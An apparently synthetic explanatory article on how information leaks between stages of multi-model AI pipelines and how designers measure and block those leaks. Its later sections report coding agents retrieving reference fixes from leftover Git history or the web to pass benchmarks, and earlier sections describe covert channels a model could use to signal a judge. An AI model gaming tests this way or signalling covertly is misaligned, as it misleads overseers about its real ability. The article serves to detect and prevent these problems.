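# Unintended information channels between stages of multi-model pipelines

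## What a later stage is meant not to see

A multi-model pipeline is a sequence of AI models and ordinary programs in which the output of one becomes the input to the next. Each stage may be a model call, a tool, a filter, a judge or a training run. Organisations use these pipelines to answer customers, grade models and produce training data for new ones. The designs usually rely on some stage not knowing something. For example, a grader should not know whose work it has received, and a model under test should not have seen the answers. An unintended channel is any route by which a later stage can learn what the designer wanted to keep from it. Computer security researchers have studied such channels since the early 1970s, and most of their vocabulary also applies to language models.

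### One pipeline and its four secrets

Suppose a customer asks an insurer why it turned down a claim. Two language models, A and B, each draft an answer from the question and the customer's record. A third model writes a short summary of the case. A fourth, the model judge C, reads the summary and both answers, then ranks the answers. For some questions, the insurer's staff have written a reference answer, and C grades against it. The winning answers become training data for a new model, D, which will eventually replace A and B. A and B are the teachers, and D is the student.

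| Stage | What it receives | What it should not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Models A and B | The question and the customer's record | The reference answer |
| Summariser | The question and the customer's record | Nothing in this example |
| Judge C | The question, the summary, both answers, the reference answer | Who wrote which answer; the customer's record |
| Student D | The questions and the winning answers | The traits of A and B |

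A secret is a fact that a given stage should not learn, whether or not it is confidential to anyone else. The definition has to name the stage because stages need different information. C needs the reference answer, which would spoil the test if A or B had it, while A and B need the record, which C does not need. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) makes the same point about systems of cooperating agents, where a leak is a value reaching the wrong recipient, and a filter that blanked the value everywhere would also remove it for recipients entitled to it. Leakage is how much better a stage can guess the secret after seeing its input. With two possible authors and no clues, C would guess right half the time. If it guessed right 80% of the time after reading the answers, the leakage would be 30 percentage points.

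Real pipelines have much the same parts. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open language models, describes how the developers collected answers from other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and filtered them. For one version, they also added pairs of answers ranked by a model judge. They then trained the new models on the resulting data.

Authorship matters because the ranking has to be fair. C may well be the same model as A, and model judges tend to rate their own text above other text of equal quality, which is known as self-preference. An unfair ranking also harms D, because D is trained on the winners.

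If A has already seen the reference answer, a correct reply is no evidence that A can handle the next claim. A may see the answer in the prompt or, months earlier, in its training data. To guard against exposure in training, *Olmo 3* removed training material that overlapped with its test sets. It compared sequences of eight tokens (words or fragments of words) and set the limit at half of the sequences in a test item. Such a filter catches copies but would miss a good paraphrase.

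The customer's record is meant to be kept from C for ordinary privacy reasons. C may run on another company's servers, and its prompts may stay in logs for years, so each stage that receives the record is another place it can leak from.

The traits of A and B are the least familiar of the things D is meant not to see. D should learn how to explain a refused claim without picking up A's habit of introducing itself under another company's brand, or any subtler leaning that nobody inspecting D would think to look for. The *Olmo 3* team removed answers that mentioned other model developers or gave another model's identity. Such filters work on traits that show up in words, but they cannot catch subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no meaningful connection with that trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports traits passing through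 a judge's scores, though the judge in its main experimental design was a version of the student's own base model. C might therefore pass traits to D as well.

### Metadata, style and intermediate outputs

Metadata is information passed along with a text, such as a file name, a timestamp or a field naming the model. A program that gives C two files called "answer_model_A" and "answer_model_B" reveals which model wrote each answer. The effect of a label on its own is hard to measure, since a judge that reads a text also sees its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having ten models judge sets of story constraints picked from a shared pool, which have no writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. A set's score rose when the researchers labelled it as the judge's own and fell when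 they labelled it as another's, regardless of who had picked it.

Style is harder to remove, because it is part of the text that the judge has to read. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, in random order and without names, and was instructed not to infer which model had written which answer. To control for answer quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave that same answer. On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did, out of a possible seven. All eight favoured their own answers, by 0.32 to 2.94 positions.

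Ansari and colleagues reran the test on 200 of the questions with the model names showing. The bias fell slightly, from 1.24 positions to 1.15, so hiding the names had not reduced it. This seems to conflict slightly with Chae and colleagues' result on labels. One likely reason is that Chae and colleagues told the judge which work was its own, while Ansari and colleagues labelled each answer with a model's name, which helps a judge recognize its own work only if it knows its own name.

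It is unclear how much of the 1.22 positions is due to style in the narrow sense. A model that rates a certain treatment as correct will recommend it as an author and reward it as a judge, and the experiment cannot separate this from a bias towards familiar phrasing. The standard of comparison was also a panel of other models, and the review by physicians was still incomplete. Despite both doubts, the practical point for a pipeline designer is that C can favour A's answers without identifying A as their author.

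Intermediate outputs are anything one stage produces for another stage rather than for the user, such as summaries, notes, messages and entries in a shared memory. In the example, the summary is the obvious risk, because the summariser has read the whole record and a phrase such as "given the earlier cancer diagnosis" would pass the most sensitive line in it to C. *AgentLeak* (2026), a privacy benchmark for multi-agent systems, reports a violation rate of 68.8% for messages between agents and 27.2% for final outputs, across 4,979 runs with five production models in healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. An auditor who read only the final outputs would have missed 41.7% of the violations, so a clean reply to the customer is weak evidence about what C saw.

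Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Facts Without Rules* that when one agent summarizes a case for the next, the summary tends to keep the facts but drop the rules about who may use them. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that a later stage can also infer a sensitive attribute from intermediate messages that are statistically related to it. For example, a summary that leaves out a patient's diagnosis might still reveal it by naming a specialist clinic.

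### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the underlying difficulty. A customer runs somebody else's program, the service, on confidential data. The service needs the data to do its work, but its owner must not get hold of them. The customer must do more than block access to files, because the service can leak the data in several ways. It can keep the data until its owner calls it, write them to a file, or lock and unlock a file in a pattern that another program reads as bits. It can also send a signal by slowing the whole machine down and speeding it up again, or encode the data in the amount of its bill, which the owner has every right to see.

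Lampson sorted these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, by which he meant anything not intended to transfer information, such as the load on the system. Usage has since shifted. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Anderson (2020) distinguishes side channels from covert channels by intent. A side channel leaks by accident, through a medium that nobody designed for communication, while a covert channel leaks on purpose. The *covert channel* entry in NIST's official US glossary is consistent with this, since it requires two cooperating parties who move information against the security policy without exceeding their access rights. In a storage channel, one party writes to a place that another later reads, and NIST's *covert storage channel* entry describes the deliberate form. Because "storage" refers to the medium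 and not the intent, a leftover file can be either a side channel or a covert channel.

Each of these has a counterpart in the insurer's pipeline. If A saves its notes in a folder that C can open, the folder is a storage channel. If A is reliably slower than B, the order in which their answers arrive is a side channel that reveals which model wrote which answer. If A ends its answers with a phrase that C has learnt to look for, the phrase is a covert channel between them. The answers correspond to Lampson's bill, since C is supposed to read them.

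The same medium can serve as both a side channel and a covert channel. Anderson recalls a school computing centre in 1972 where a radio near the IBM 1401 gave off a whistle that varied with the data in the machine, which made it a side channel. A schoolmate then wrote subroutines of different lengths to make the computer play tunes. Using the same method as a covert channel would require only a secret to send and someone to receive it.

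Lampson's remedy for the bill, which he called masking, is to have the customer work out the amount and let the service only accept or refuse the job. The service can then encode information only in whether it refuses. Masking cannot be used for the main product of a language model pipeline, because an insurer that could dictate the answers would not need A and B. The pipeline can still use the easier alternative of limiting how much a channel can carry. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits.

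Whether leaking a few bits is harmless depends on the secret. One bit is enough to reveal which of two models wrote the first answer. Schroeder de Witt (2026) extends this point to deliberate senders in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*. A conventional program has no reason to leak one part of a record rather than another, but a capable agent can work out which single fact would do the most harm, such as whether the customer has a particular diagnosis, and use the whole channel to send it. Limiting the amount of information therefore no longer limits the damage. The argument is theoretical, and it requires the sender and receiver to share an understanding of which fact is worth sending.

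Most of the evidence on model pipelines concerns accidental channels. Nobody asked the judges in the clinical experiment to favour themselves, and an agent that copies a diagnosis into a message is usually just being thorough. Tests are more reliable for accidental leaks than for deliberate ones. An accidental leak will be roughly the same next week if the models and prompts don't change, so measuring it on a sample helps predict later leakage. A deliberate sender can change its encoding or stop sending while it is being observed.

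### Noninterference as the ideal

If limits on quantity are a compromise, the full standard is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for groups of users on a shared machine: group G does not interfere with group G′ if nothing that G does has any effect on what G′ can see. In notation:

view<sub>u</sub>(w) = view<sub>u</sub>(purge<sub>G</sub>(w)), for every sequence of commands w and every user u in G′

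The left side is what user u sees after the machine carries out all the commands in w, and the right side is what u sees if every command from G is first deleted from w. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, interprets the formula to mean that information flows from one party to another exactly when the first party's actions change what the second perceives. In a pipeline, the test is to change the secret, keep everything else fixed, and check that the stage observes the same thing. Language models' outputs are partly random, so the test has to compare probabilities rather than single runs. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, proved a probabilistic noninterference theorem for a programming language used to write AI agents. Other systems approach the same ideal by attaching ordered security labels to data.

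Of the insurer's four secrets, only the reference answer can meet this standard without breaking the pipeline. If the staff write it after A and B have finished, or keep it on a machine that neither can reach, changing it cannot alter what A and B receive. If the question is an old one, however, training data from earlier years could still contain the answer. The customer's record fails because the answers depend on it, as they should, and C reads the answers. Authorship fails because two models rarely write the same text, and the traits of A and B fail because D learns from sentences that A and B wrote.

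Goguen and Meseguer explicitly exclude from their approach what someone can infer, by logic or statistics, from information they are authorised to have. C is authorised to read the answers, so the approach does not cover C inferring the author from the style.

Rushby offers a partial solution for the record. In his example of an encryption device, messages may pass from the secret side to the public side only through the cipher, except for their address headers, which take a separate bypass. The insurer can adopt a similar rule that facts from the record reach C only through the summariser, provided that A and B also send their answers through it. This rule does not limit what the summariser may let through, which Rushby treats as a separate problem for his own components. For that, the insurer needs a stated limit and a way to measure whether the summaries keep to it.

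## Setting the rule for each stage and measuring leakage

"C must not see the customer's record" is too vague to test. C has to know something of what the record contains, because it cannot compare two explanations of a refused claim without knowing why the insurer refused it. A testable rule names the secret, the stage that must not learn it, what that stage may know anyway, and how much leakage the designer will accept. The insurer might write:

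| Secret | Stage | What the stage may know | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Models A and B | The question, the record, the policy wording | None: changing the reference answer changes nothing in the prompts to A and B |
| Who wrote which answer | Judge C | The content of both answers | Changing a clue to the author changes no more verdicts than a plain rerun |
| The customer's record | Judge C | The reason for the refusal, the policy clause, the date of the claim | C can guess the diagnosis at most 5 percentage points better than from the permitted facts alone |
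| The traits of A and B | Student D | How to explain a refused claim | D shows a trait no more often than a student whose teacher lacked it |

Leakage is measured against what C can infer from the permitted facts alone. If those facts include that the insurer refused the claim under a clause on dental work, C can guess that the customer saw a dentist, and nothing has leaked. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) uses elections as an example of permitted release, since the published tally has to reveal something about the votes. With six voters choosing at random between two candidates, the tally raises the chance of guessing every vote correctly from 1 in 64 to 7 in 64.

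The limit for the record applies to what C receives, because a diagnosis does harm once it reaches C's prompt and logs. Authorship does harm only if it affects the ranking, so its limit applies to what C does.

Each rule also needs a list of channels, since the form of a channel determines which tests work on it. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* distinguishes seven. Final outputs, messages between agents and visible reasoning logs are free text, and a model handing on a task in a message usually restates it in its own words. Tool-call arguments and shared memory hold each value in its own field, which is easier to search. Tool results and finished files mix free text and separate fields. The paper also notes whether each recipient belonged to the original scenario or was added by the system's design. The insurer's summariser was added by the design, since it exists only because somebody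 split up the work.

### Canary strings

The easiest test uses a canary, a unique marker that the designer plants upstream and searches for downstream. The insurer could add a made-up reference number to a few hundred test records, then search for it in the summaries, C's prompts, the logs and D's training file. Twelve random hexadecimal digits have about 280 trillion possible values, so a match is almost certainly a copy.

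*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark for discrimination by AI agents, describes the search in two steps. A program first looks for the exact token, ignoring capitals and extra spaces. It then slides a window of the token's length along the text and computes at each position

similarity = 1 − (single-character edits needed to turn the window into the token) / (length of the longer of the two)

The search uses the highest value, so it also finds a token with a changed character or an inserted space. The benchmark's developers put the same token in their public repository and in every item of an unpublished test set. A model that reproduces the token may have trained on the public copy, so a match is evidence of exposure to the private set only if the model's developers never had the repository. The insurer can avoid this problem by planting a different token in each place.

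Canaries detect copied text but miss paraphrased information. A summariser that drops a meaningless number but keeps "the earlier cancer diagnosis" passes the test. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports that only 31% of canaries planted in training data survived when a paraphraser rewrote all of it. The overall detection score still fell only from 0.902 to 0.864, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper attributes this to some of its canaries being unusual associations between topics, which survive rewording. An invented fact, such as an allergy to a rare plant, is therefore more likely to survive paraphrasing than an invented number, but someone then has to search for its meaning.

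Earlier work cited in *Excess Separability* (2026) reports that filters for test answers in training data have the same weakness, and that the paraphrases they miss still raise scores. In *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), exact matching flagged 338 of 2,564 test items as present in a training corpus, and a search that also accepts similar words and changed numbers found 36 more. Exact matching missed about a tenth of the items the two searches found together, and it is unknown how many both missed.

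A canary can also go undetected because no query prompted the model to reveal it. *ContextLeak* (2025) places canaries in a model's context and has a language model repeatedly rewrite the query so that the answer better reveals whether the canary is there. This gives a closer estimate of worst-case leakage than searching a week of ordinary traffic.

### Probes

To catch paraphrase and subtler clues, the designer can train a probe, a classifier that guesses the secret from what C receives. This takes a few thousand examples with known secrets, most for training and the rest for testing. All the examples from one customer must go in the same set, or the classifier may recognise the customer instead of the diagnosis. For the authorship rule, the probe is an authorship classifier.

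Apart from sampling error, a probe's accuracy is a floor on the leakage. Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *F-BLEAU*, measure leakage against the Bayes risk, which is the error rate of an ideal guesser who knows every probability involved:

R* = 1 − Σ<sub>y</sub> max<sub>s</sub> P(s) P(y | s)

Here s runs over the possible secrets and y over everything the stage might receive. No real probe can beat R* in the long run, so a stage's input always reveals at least as much as the probe finds.

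Accuracy alone is hard to compare between secrets, because guessing one of two authors is easier than guessing one of fifty diagnoses. Measuring leakage in bits solves this problem. The entropy H(S) = −Σ P(s) log<sub>2</sub> P(s) is the uncertainty about the secret S beforehand, and H(S|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains given the stage's input Y. The difference between them, the mutual information I(S;Y), is the leakage. Nobody can calculate H(S|Y) directly for a page of text, but Fano's inequality gives an upper bound on it from the probe's error rate e.

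Suppose somebody sees only the probe's guess and wants to know the true secret. Finding out whether the guess is right takes at most h(e) = −e log<sub>2</sub> e − (1−e) log<sub>2</sub>(1−e) bits on average. If it is right, nothing remains to learn. If it is wrong, which happens a fraction e of the time, the secret is one of the other |S|−1 values, and identifying it takes at most log<sub>2</sub>(|S|−1) bits. The uncertainty after seeing the guess is therefore at most h(e) + e log<sub>2</sub>(|S|−1). Since the probe worked out its guess from Y, Y itself cannot leave more uncertainty than the guess does. Subtracting from H(S) gives

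I(S;Y) ≥ H(S) − h(e) − e log<sub>2</sub>(|S|−1)

If two authors are equally likely and a probe picks the right one 75% of the time, H(S) is 1 bit and h(0.25) is 0.81 bits. The last term is zero because only one other author remains when the probe is wrong. The input therefore leaks at least 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 bits about the author.

Smith argues that mutual information is a poor guide when the danger is a single correct guess. His alternative starts from vulnerability, V(S), the chance of guessing the secret in one try. Beforehand, this is the probability of the likeliest value. After the stage has seen Y, it is V(S|Y) = 1 − R*. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the ratio:

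min-entropy leakage = log<sub>2</sub> ( V(S|Y) / V(S) )

The same probe gives log<sub>2</sub>(0.75/0.5), or 0.58 bits, and a better probe would give more.

The choice of measure matters most for leaks that are rare but complete. Smith compares two programs, here with a 64-bit secret. The first reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and almost nothing otherwise, while the second always reveals the last nine bits. By mutual information they leak 8.2 and 9 bits, so the first looks slightly safer, even though an observer can guess its whole secret at least one time in eight, compared with 1 in 2<sup>55</sup> for the second. Their min-entropy leakage is about 61 and 9 bits. A summariser that names the diagnosis in one summary out of eight resembles the first program, so the insurer should use min-entropy leakage for the record. If some diagnoses are more sensitive than others, it can use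 g-leakage, which generalises min-entropy leakage by giving each guess its own value to the guesser. *On the Compositionality of Quantitative Information Flow* (2016) defines this measure.

A probe that outputs probabilities gives a second lower bound on mutual information. The bound is H(S) minus the probe's cross-entropy, which is the average of −log<sub>2</sub> of the probability it gave to the true value. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, used cross-entropy to measure how much models reveal about a number they were told to protect while doing unrelated tasks. A two-digit number carries 6.64 bits. For Claude Opus 4.6, the lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits, so at least 4.58 bits leaked. But the best probe got both digits right for every number in the test sample, which by Fano's inequality implies a leak of the full 6.64 bits.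 The cross-entropy bound was lower because the probe was underconfident, which is a reason to calculate both bounds and keep the higher one. These figures are the highest leakage found across 18 kinds of prompt. Requests for lists of numbers leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

#### How many examples a probe needs

A probe with no information will sometimes score 55% by luck. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in its statistics handbook, shows how to derive the number of trials from a normal approximation. For a one-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the formula is

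n = [ (1.645 √(p<sub>0</sub>(1−p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 √(p<sub>1</sub>(1−p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ]²

With p<sub>0</sub> = 0.50 and p<sub>1</sub> = 0.55, the numerator is 1.24. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 620 test examples, on top of those used for training. Distinguishing 75% from 50% takes only 23 examples. The examples must be independent, so ten answers to each of 62 questions would not be enough.

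#### Why a failed probe proves nothing

A probe's score of 50% on 620 examples means only that this probe, with this much training, detected no leakage. Cherubin and colleagues point out that no estimator has guaranteed accuracy on a finite sample, and that each will do better than the others on some systems and worse on others. In one of their simulations, a nearest-neighbour classifier needed 333 examples where counting frequencies needed 35,016. On a system they designed to mislead the classifier, it needed 29,863 examples, while counting needed 22,908. They recommend trying several methods.

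Fairoze and colleagues show how much the choice of probe can matter. Claude Opus 4.6 carried out routine writing tasks with some of a user's stored memories in its context, and the probes predicted whether a particular memory was there. A language model that checked for explicit mentions had an advantage (correct-detection rate minus false-alarm rate) of 0.058, while a small model trained on Claude's outputs reached 0.319. Part of that gap comes from the trained probe flagging memories far more often. When both had a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, the trained probe still led, but by much less, detecting 14.0% of the memories compared with 8.2% for the language model. The test covered only one user profile.

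A reader model with no special training can detect more leaked information than the model that wrote the text. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and had them write a story. The word never appeared in the text, but a model shown two stories could pick the one written with that word up to 79% of the time. DeepSeek V3.2 picked correctly between its own stories 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 87% of the time on the same stories. The researchers tested each pair in both orders because some reader models strongly preferred whichever story came first. Short jokes leaked nothing, so a brief reply to a customer may leak less than these stories.

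Their experiment also produced scores far below chance. When they told GPT-5.4 to avoid every theme connected with the word, the same model, acting as reader, guessed correctly only 8.8% of the time. Reversing each guess would make it right 91.2% of the time, which by Fano's inequality implies a leak of at least 0.57 bits per story. A test only for accuracy above 50% would miss this leak. Testing for accuracy both above and below 50% raises the sample needed to detect a 5-point difference from about 620 to about 780.

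### Changing only the secret

A successful probe shows that C's input contains the secret, but C may not use it. To check whether it does, the designer applies the noninterference test to C's output, changing only the secret and counting how many verdicts change.

To test the record, the insurer swaps the diagnosis for another with no bearing on the claim, writes a new summary, and gives C that summary with the original answers from A and B. If the new diagnosis affected the merits of the claim, the verdict ought to change, so a change would not be evidence of a leak. As a control, the insurer writes a second summary of the unchanged record, because the wording of summaries varies between runs.

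The other secrets need different tests. For the reference answer, a program can directly compare the prompts to A and B before and after the answer is changed, without using statistics. Authorship can't be tested as cleanly, because changing who wrote a text also changes its style, but the insurer can switch the labels, file names or order. For D, each comparison requires training another student.

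The control is needed because a model judge can give different verdicts on the same input. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, with the model version fixed and the temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, at zero. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, reports an average of 13.6% for two older OpenAI models, but at a higher temperature and with the answers in random order, so the figure includes order effects. Yagubyan also counts changes as the share of runs that disagree with the majority verdict. If that share is 14%, two runs picked at random will disagree 24% of the time. The insurer therefore has to rerun its own judge to get a baseline, rather than use a published rate, and count changes the same way in both arms.

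*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) illustrates the method by changing only the order of the two answers. Four small open models judged 100 pairs. None changed a verdict when the same order was repeated, but each changed between 19 and 47 verdicts when the order was swapped. A judge can thus be perfectly repeatable and still depend on something irrelevant. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable of 17 judges on a standard set of chat questions, yet swapping the order changed 18.9% of its verdicts, compared with 3.8% for Claude Opus 4.6.

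Suppose the insurer puts 500 items in each arm. Changing the diagnosis alters 45 verdicts (9%), and plain reruns alter 20 (4%). The combined rate is 6.5%, so

z = (0.09 − 0.04) / √(0.065 × 0.935 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 3.2

If the diagnosis had no effect, a value this high would occur less than once in a thousand tries. The diagnosis changes an estimated 5 more verdicts in every 100 than noise does. Smaller effects take more items to detect. Distinguishing 5% from 4%, for example, would take about 5,300 items per arm at the same error rates as before.

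This calculation assumes that the two arms contain different items. It is usually better to use the same items in both and run each one three times: once as it stands, once more unchanged, and once with the changed diagnosis. The results are then paired, so the right test is McNemar's, which uses only the items that changed in one arm but not the other. If b items changed only with the new diagnosis and c changed only on the rerun, z = (b − c)/√(b + c). If ten of the insurer's items change in both arms, b is 35, c is 10 and z rises to 3.7. Such overlap is likely, since Ayyagari found that instability was concentrated in close calls. McNemar's test also suits two probes scored on the same examples, such as one that reads only the permitted facts and one that reads everything C receives.

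Counting changed verdicts can miss leakage. Suppose C picks A's answer half the time on some very close calls, and changing the secret raises that to 60%. Two runs will disagree half the time whether or not the secret changes between them, so the count stays the same. The insurer should also compare how often A wins in each arm.

If neither comparison finds a difference, the authorship rule holds for the current version of C, within the precision of the sample. The clues are still in the input, so the next version may use them. This result does not support the rule for the record, because that rule limits what C receives.

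### How small leaks add up

Every message can stay within its limit while the messages together reveal the secret. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) builds test cases in which one agent holds a table matching ID numbers to names and another holds a table matching the same numbers to products. Neither table shows who bought what, but anyone who can query both agents can work it out. For two inputs Y<sub>1</sub> and Y<sub>2</sub>, the total leakage is

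I(S; Y<sub>1</sub>, Y<sub>2</sub>) = I(S; Y<sub>1</sub>) + I(S; Y<sub>2</sub> | Y<sub>1</sub>)

The last term measures what Y<sub>2</sub> reveals to someone who already has Y<sub>1</sub>, which can be much more than Y<sub>2</sub> reveals alone. In the insurer's case, the summary might give the clinic's town, and A's answer might give the month of treatment. A probe that reads them separately could miss a diagnosis that is obvious from both together, so the probe should read everything C receives about a case at once. Measuring leakage by channel can also hide this effect. *AgentLeak* records whether each channel leaked in a run, but not which fields leaked through it.

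Channels that leak the same amount per message can also leak different totals over many messages. Smith compares checking a guess against a password with asking whether a secret number is larger than a guess. By his measure, a single yes-or-no answer leaks 1 bit in either case. But ten password checks can have at most 11 distinct outcomes and leak 3.5 bits in total, while ten well-chosen questions about size can have 1,024 outcomes and leak 10 bits. Adding up the most that each message could carry gives a safe upper limit on the total, though often a very loose one.

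Repetition is the simplest way for a small leak to grow. Suppose A's answer always comes first and a probe identifies the author of a single answer 55% of the time, which just meets a 5-point limit. If its errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time over 101 answers and about 95% over 270. Randomizing the order separately for each question prevents this, because identifying A's answer to one question then reveals nothing about the order in the next.

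## Removing metadata and leftover files

File names, dates and old versions of a document are clues outside the text, like the order of two answers, which the designer can randomise. These clues are easier to remove than writing style because the later stage rarely needs them, but the designer has to find them all first. The table lists the common ones.

| What travels with the text | What it can reveal | What to do |
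|---|---|---|
| Model names | The author | Delete |
| File paths | The author, the customer or the stage that wrote the file | Replace with neutral names |
| Timestamps | Which model is slower; which files somebody changed last | Set to one fixed value |
| Identifiers | The customer, or where to look up the answer | Delete, or replace with a new random value for each case |
| Item order | The author, if the order never changes | Randomise for each question |
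| Length | The author's habits; how much the record contains | Ask every model for the same range |
| Formatting | The author's habits | Convert to one template |
| Error messages | File paths, suppliers' names, values from the record | Replace with fixed codes |
| Version history | Later answers, deleted files, authors and dates | Rebuild from the current files |
| Shared caches | What another stage or customer has recently processed | Separate by stage and customer |

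Judge C does not need the model names, and a name can affect its ranking, so the insurer should delete them. The insurer can store the key linking answers to models where C cannot read it. Deletion has to leave every answer in the same format. If A reports a confidence score and B does not, blanking the score leaves an empty field that marks A's answers.

A random identifier, like the order, should be new for each case. If A is "author 7" throughout, C can connect all of A's answers. Hashing a customer number (converting it to a scrambled code by a fixed rule) does not randomise it, because anyone who has a list of customer numbers can hash each one and look for a match.

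Timestamps usually can't be removed, so the practical choice is to set them to a fixed value. *RepoClean* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents remove obsolete code, sets the access and modification times of every visible file to midnight on 1 January 2000. Otherwise an agent could see which files somebody had changed recently.

Length and formatting are harder to standardise without losing useful parts of an answer. Cutting the longer answer could remove the sentence that made it better, so it is safer to ask both models for 150 to 200 words at the start. Converting answers to plain text hides a model's tendency to use bullet points, but it also removes any table that would have helped the customer.

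An error message can name the supplier of a model or print part of a customer's record. The insurer can pass on a fixed code such as "record unavailable" and keep the full message in a log that C cannot open. This does not work if the task is about the error itself. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark on tracing bugs through a project's history, keeps the error messages in bug reports but removes links and commit identifiers that reveal the answer. It deletes those passages rather than paraphrasing them. A paraphrase could preserve the clue.

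Building each stage's input from a short list of permitted fields is safer than removing forbidden ones. If a supplier later adds a field that names the model, the field stays out by default. A list of forbidden terms can also leak information. *Silent Success* (2026) describes a software project with a filter that blocked words identifying an industry, so anyone who read the word list could identify the industry. Moving the list out of the project left a copy in the version history.

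### Coding tests that contained the answer

The best evidence on leftover files comes from tests of coding agents. SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real bug from an open-source project and the code from before the fix, then runs hidden tests on the agent's repair. Developers usually build such a test by copying the project with Git, which stores each saved state as a commit, and going back to the commit before the fix. The later commits can remain on disk, including the one that contains the reference answer.

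In November 2025, NIST reported that users of the benchmark had discovered that year that agents were finding these commits. The maintainers said they already had code to remove the later history and had wrongly believed it was sufficient. They also said that the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs and that only recent models had exploited it. According to NIST, published logs allowed outsiders to assess the effect on past results.

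CAISI, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs and found that Claude Opus 4 had sometimes read later commits, but never the fix itself. OpenAI's o3 had found newer code on the internet and used it to solve 2 of 498 tasks. CAISI also found an answer to a different test in a configuration file that agents could open.

Later models retrieved answers much more often. The files in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor with 731 public tasks, also contained later commits. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes a 2026 audit of this benchmark by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools. An AI auditor read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum effort setting, without being told which had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out.

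Cursor then sealed the history, restricted internet access and reran the test. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%. Cursor has a commercial interest in the results because it sells Composer 2.5 and prefers its own benchmark, built from private code, to public ones, though its own model had the largest drop.

Because Cursor closed both channels at once, the drops do not show how much each contributed. The web probably contributed more for Opus 4.8, which found the fix there in 57% of runs and in the Git history in 9%.

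The 63% of successes that used a retrieved fix account for about 55 of the 87.1 points, but the score fell by only 14.1, so Opus 4.8 could probably have fixed about three quarters of those bugs unaided. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a revised version of the benchmark, reports a similar pattern. A frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. Counting lookups shows how often the channel carries the answer, but measuring how much the score depends on the channel means rerunning the test without it.

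Dan and colleagues also cite SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair by Zheng and colleagues. When leakage was blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. McNemar's test gives z ≈ 12, so chance cannot explain the difference.

In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the history by comparing scores with and without the later commits, with the internet switched off in both conditions. Without the later commits, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 57.45% to 50.58%, GPT-5.4 from 59.90% to 56.58%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 53.67% to 50.01%. None of the other ten commercial models' scores changed by much more than a percentage point. But a model that does not use a channel under one prompt may use it under another. Qwen3.6 27B scored 49.68% without the later commits under its normal prompt,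 and 66.81% with them when the researchers told it to inspect the history before editing a file.

Jain found that Opus 4.6 dropped by less than 1 point on the same benchmark, even with both channels closed. The two teams used different agent software and prompts, and Jain notes that prompts affect the size of the gap. Designers should therefore measure the effect in their own pipelines.

Leftover answers do more lasting damage in training, because a model that gains reward by looking up a fix learns to look for one. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes this behaviour in an experiment that trained Qwen3-32B on uncleaned files. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 difficult tasks in an environment that no longer contained the answers, and nearly every model still searched for them. Claude Opus 4.8 did not, although Cursor had found that the same model looked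 up most of its fixes. Gui attributes the searching to training environments that leaked answers. This explanation is plausible, but Gui did not train the models and so could not test it.

### Cleaning a repository

A repository is a project's files together with their Git history. Deleting a branch does not delete its commits, because a branch is only a named pointer, or reference, to one of them. As Gui explains, Git keeps commits that nothing points to until a clean-up called garbage collection removes them. By default, this spares recent commits and any that still appear in the reflog, Git's record of where each reference used to point. A full cleaning therefore takes several steps:

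1. Make a shallow copy that contains only the starting commit, or keep the earlier history if the task needs it.
2. Delete every remote (a stored link to another copy of the project) and every reference except the starting point.
3. Clear the reflog.
4. Run garbage collection with immediate pruning, which deletes the commits that nothing points to any longer.
5. Remove hidden tests, solution files and links to the fix, then give all files the same timestamp.
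6. Install the software the task needs, then block all network access except to the model itself.

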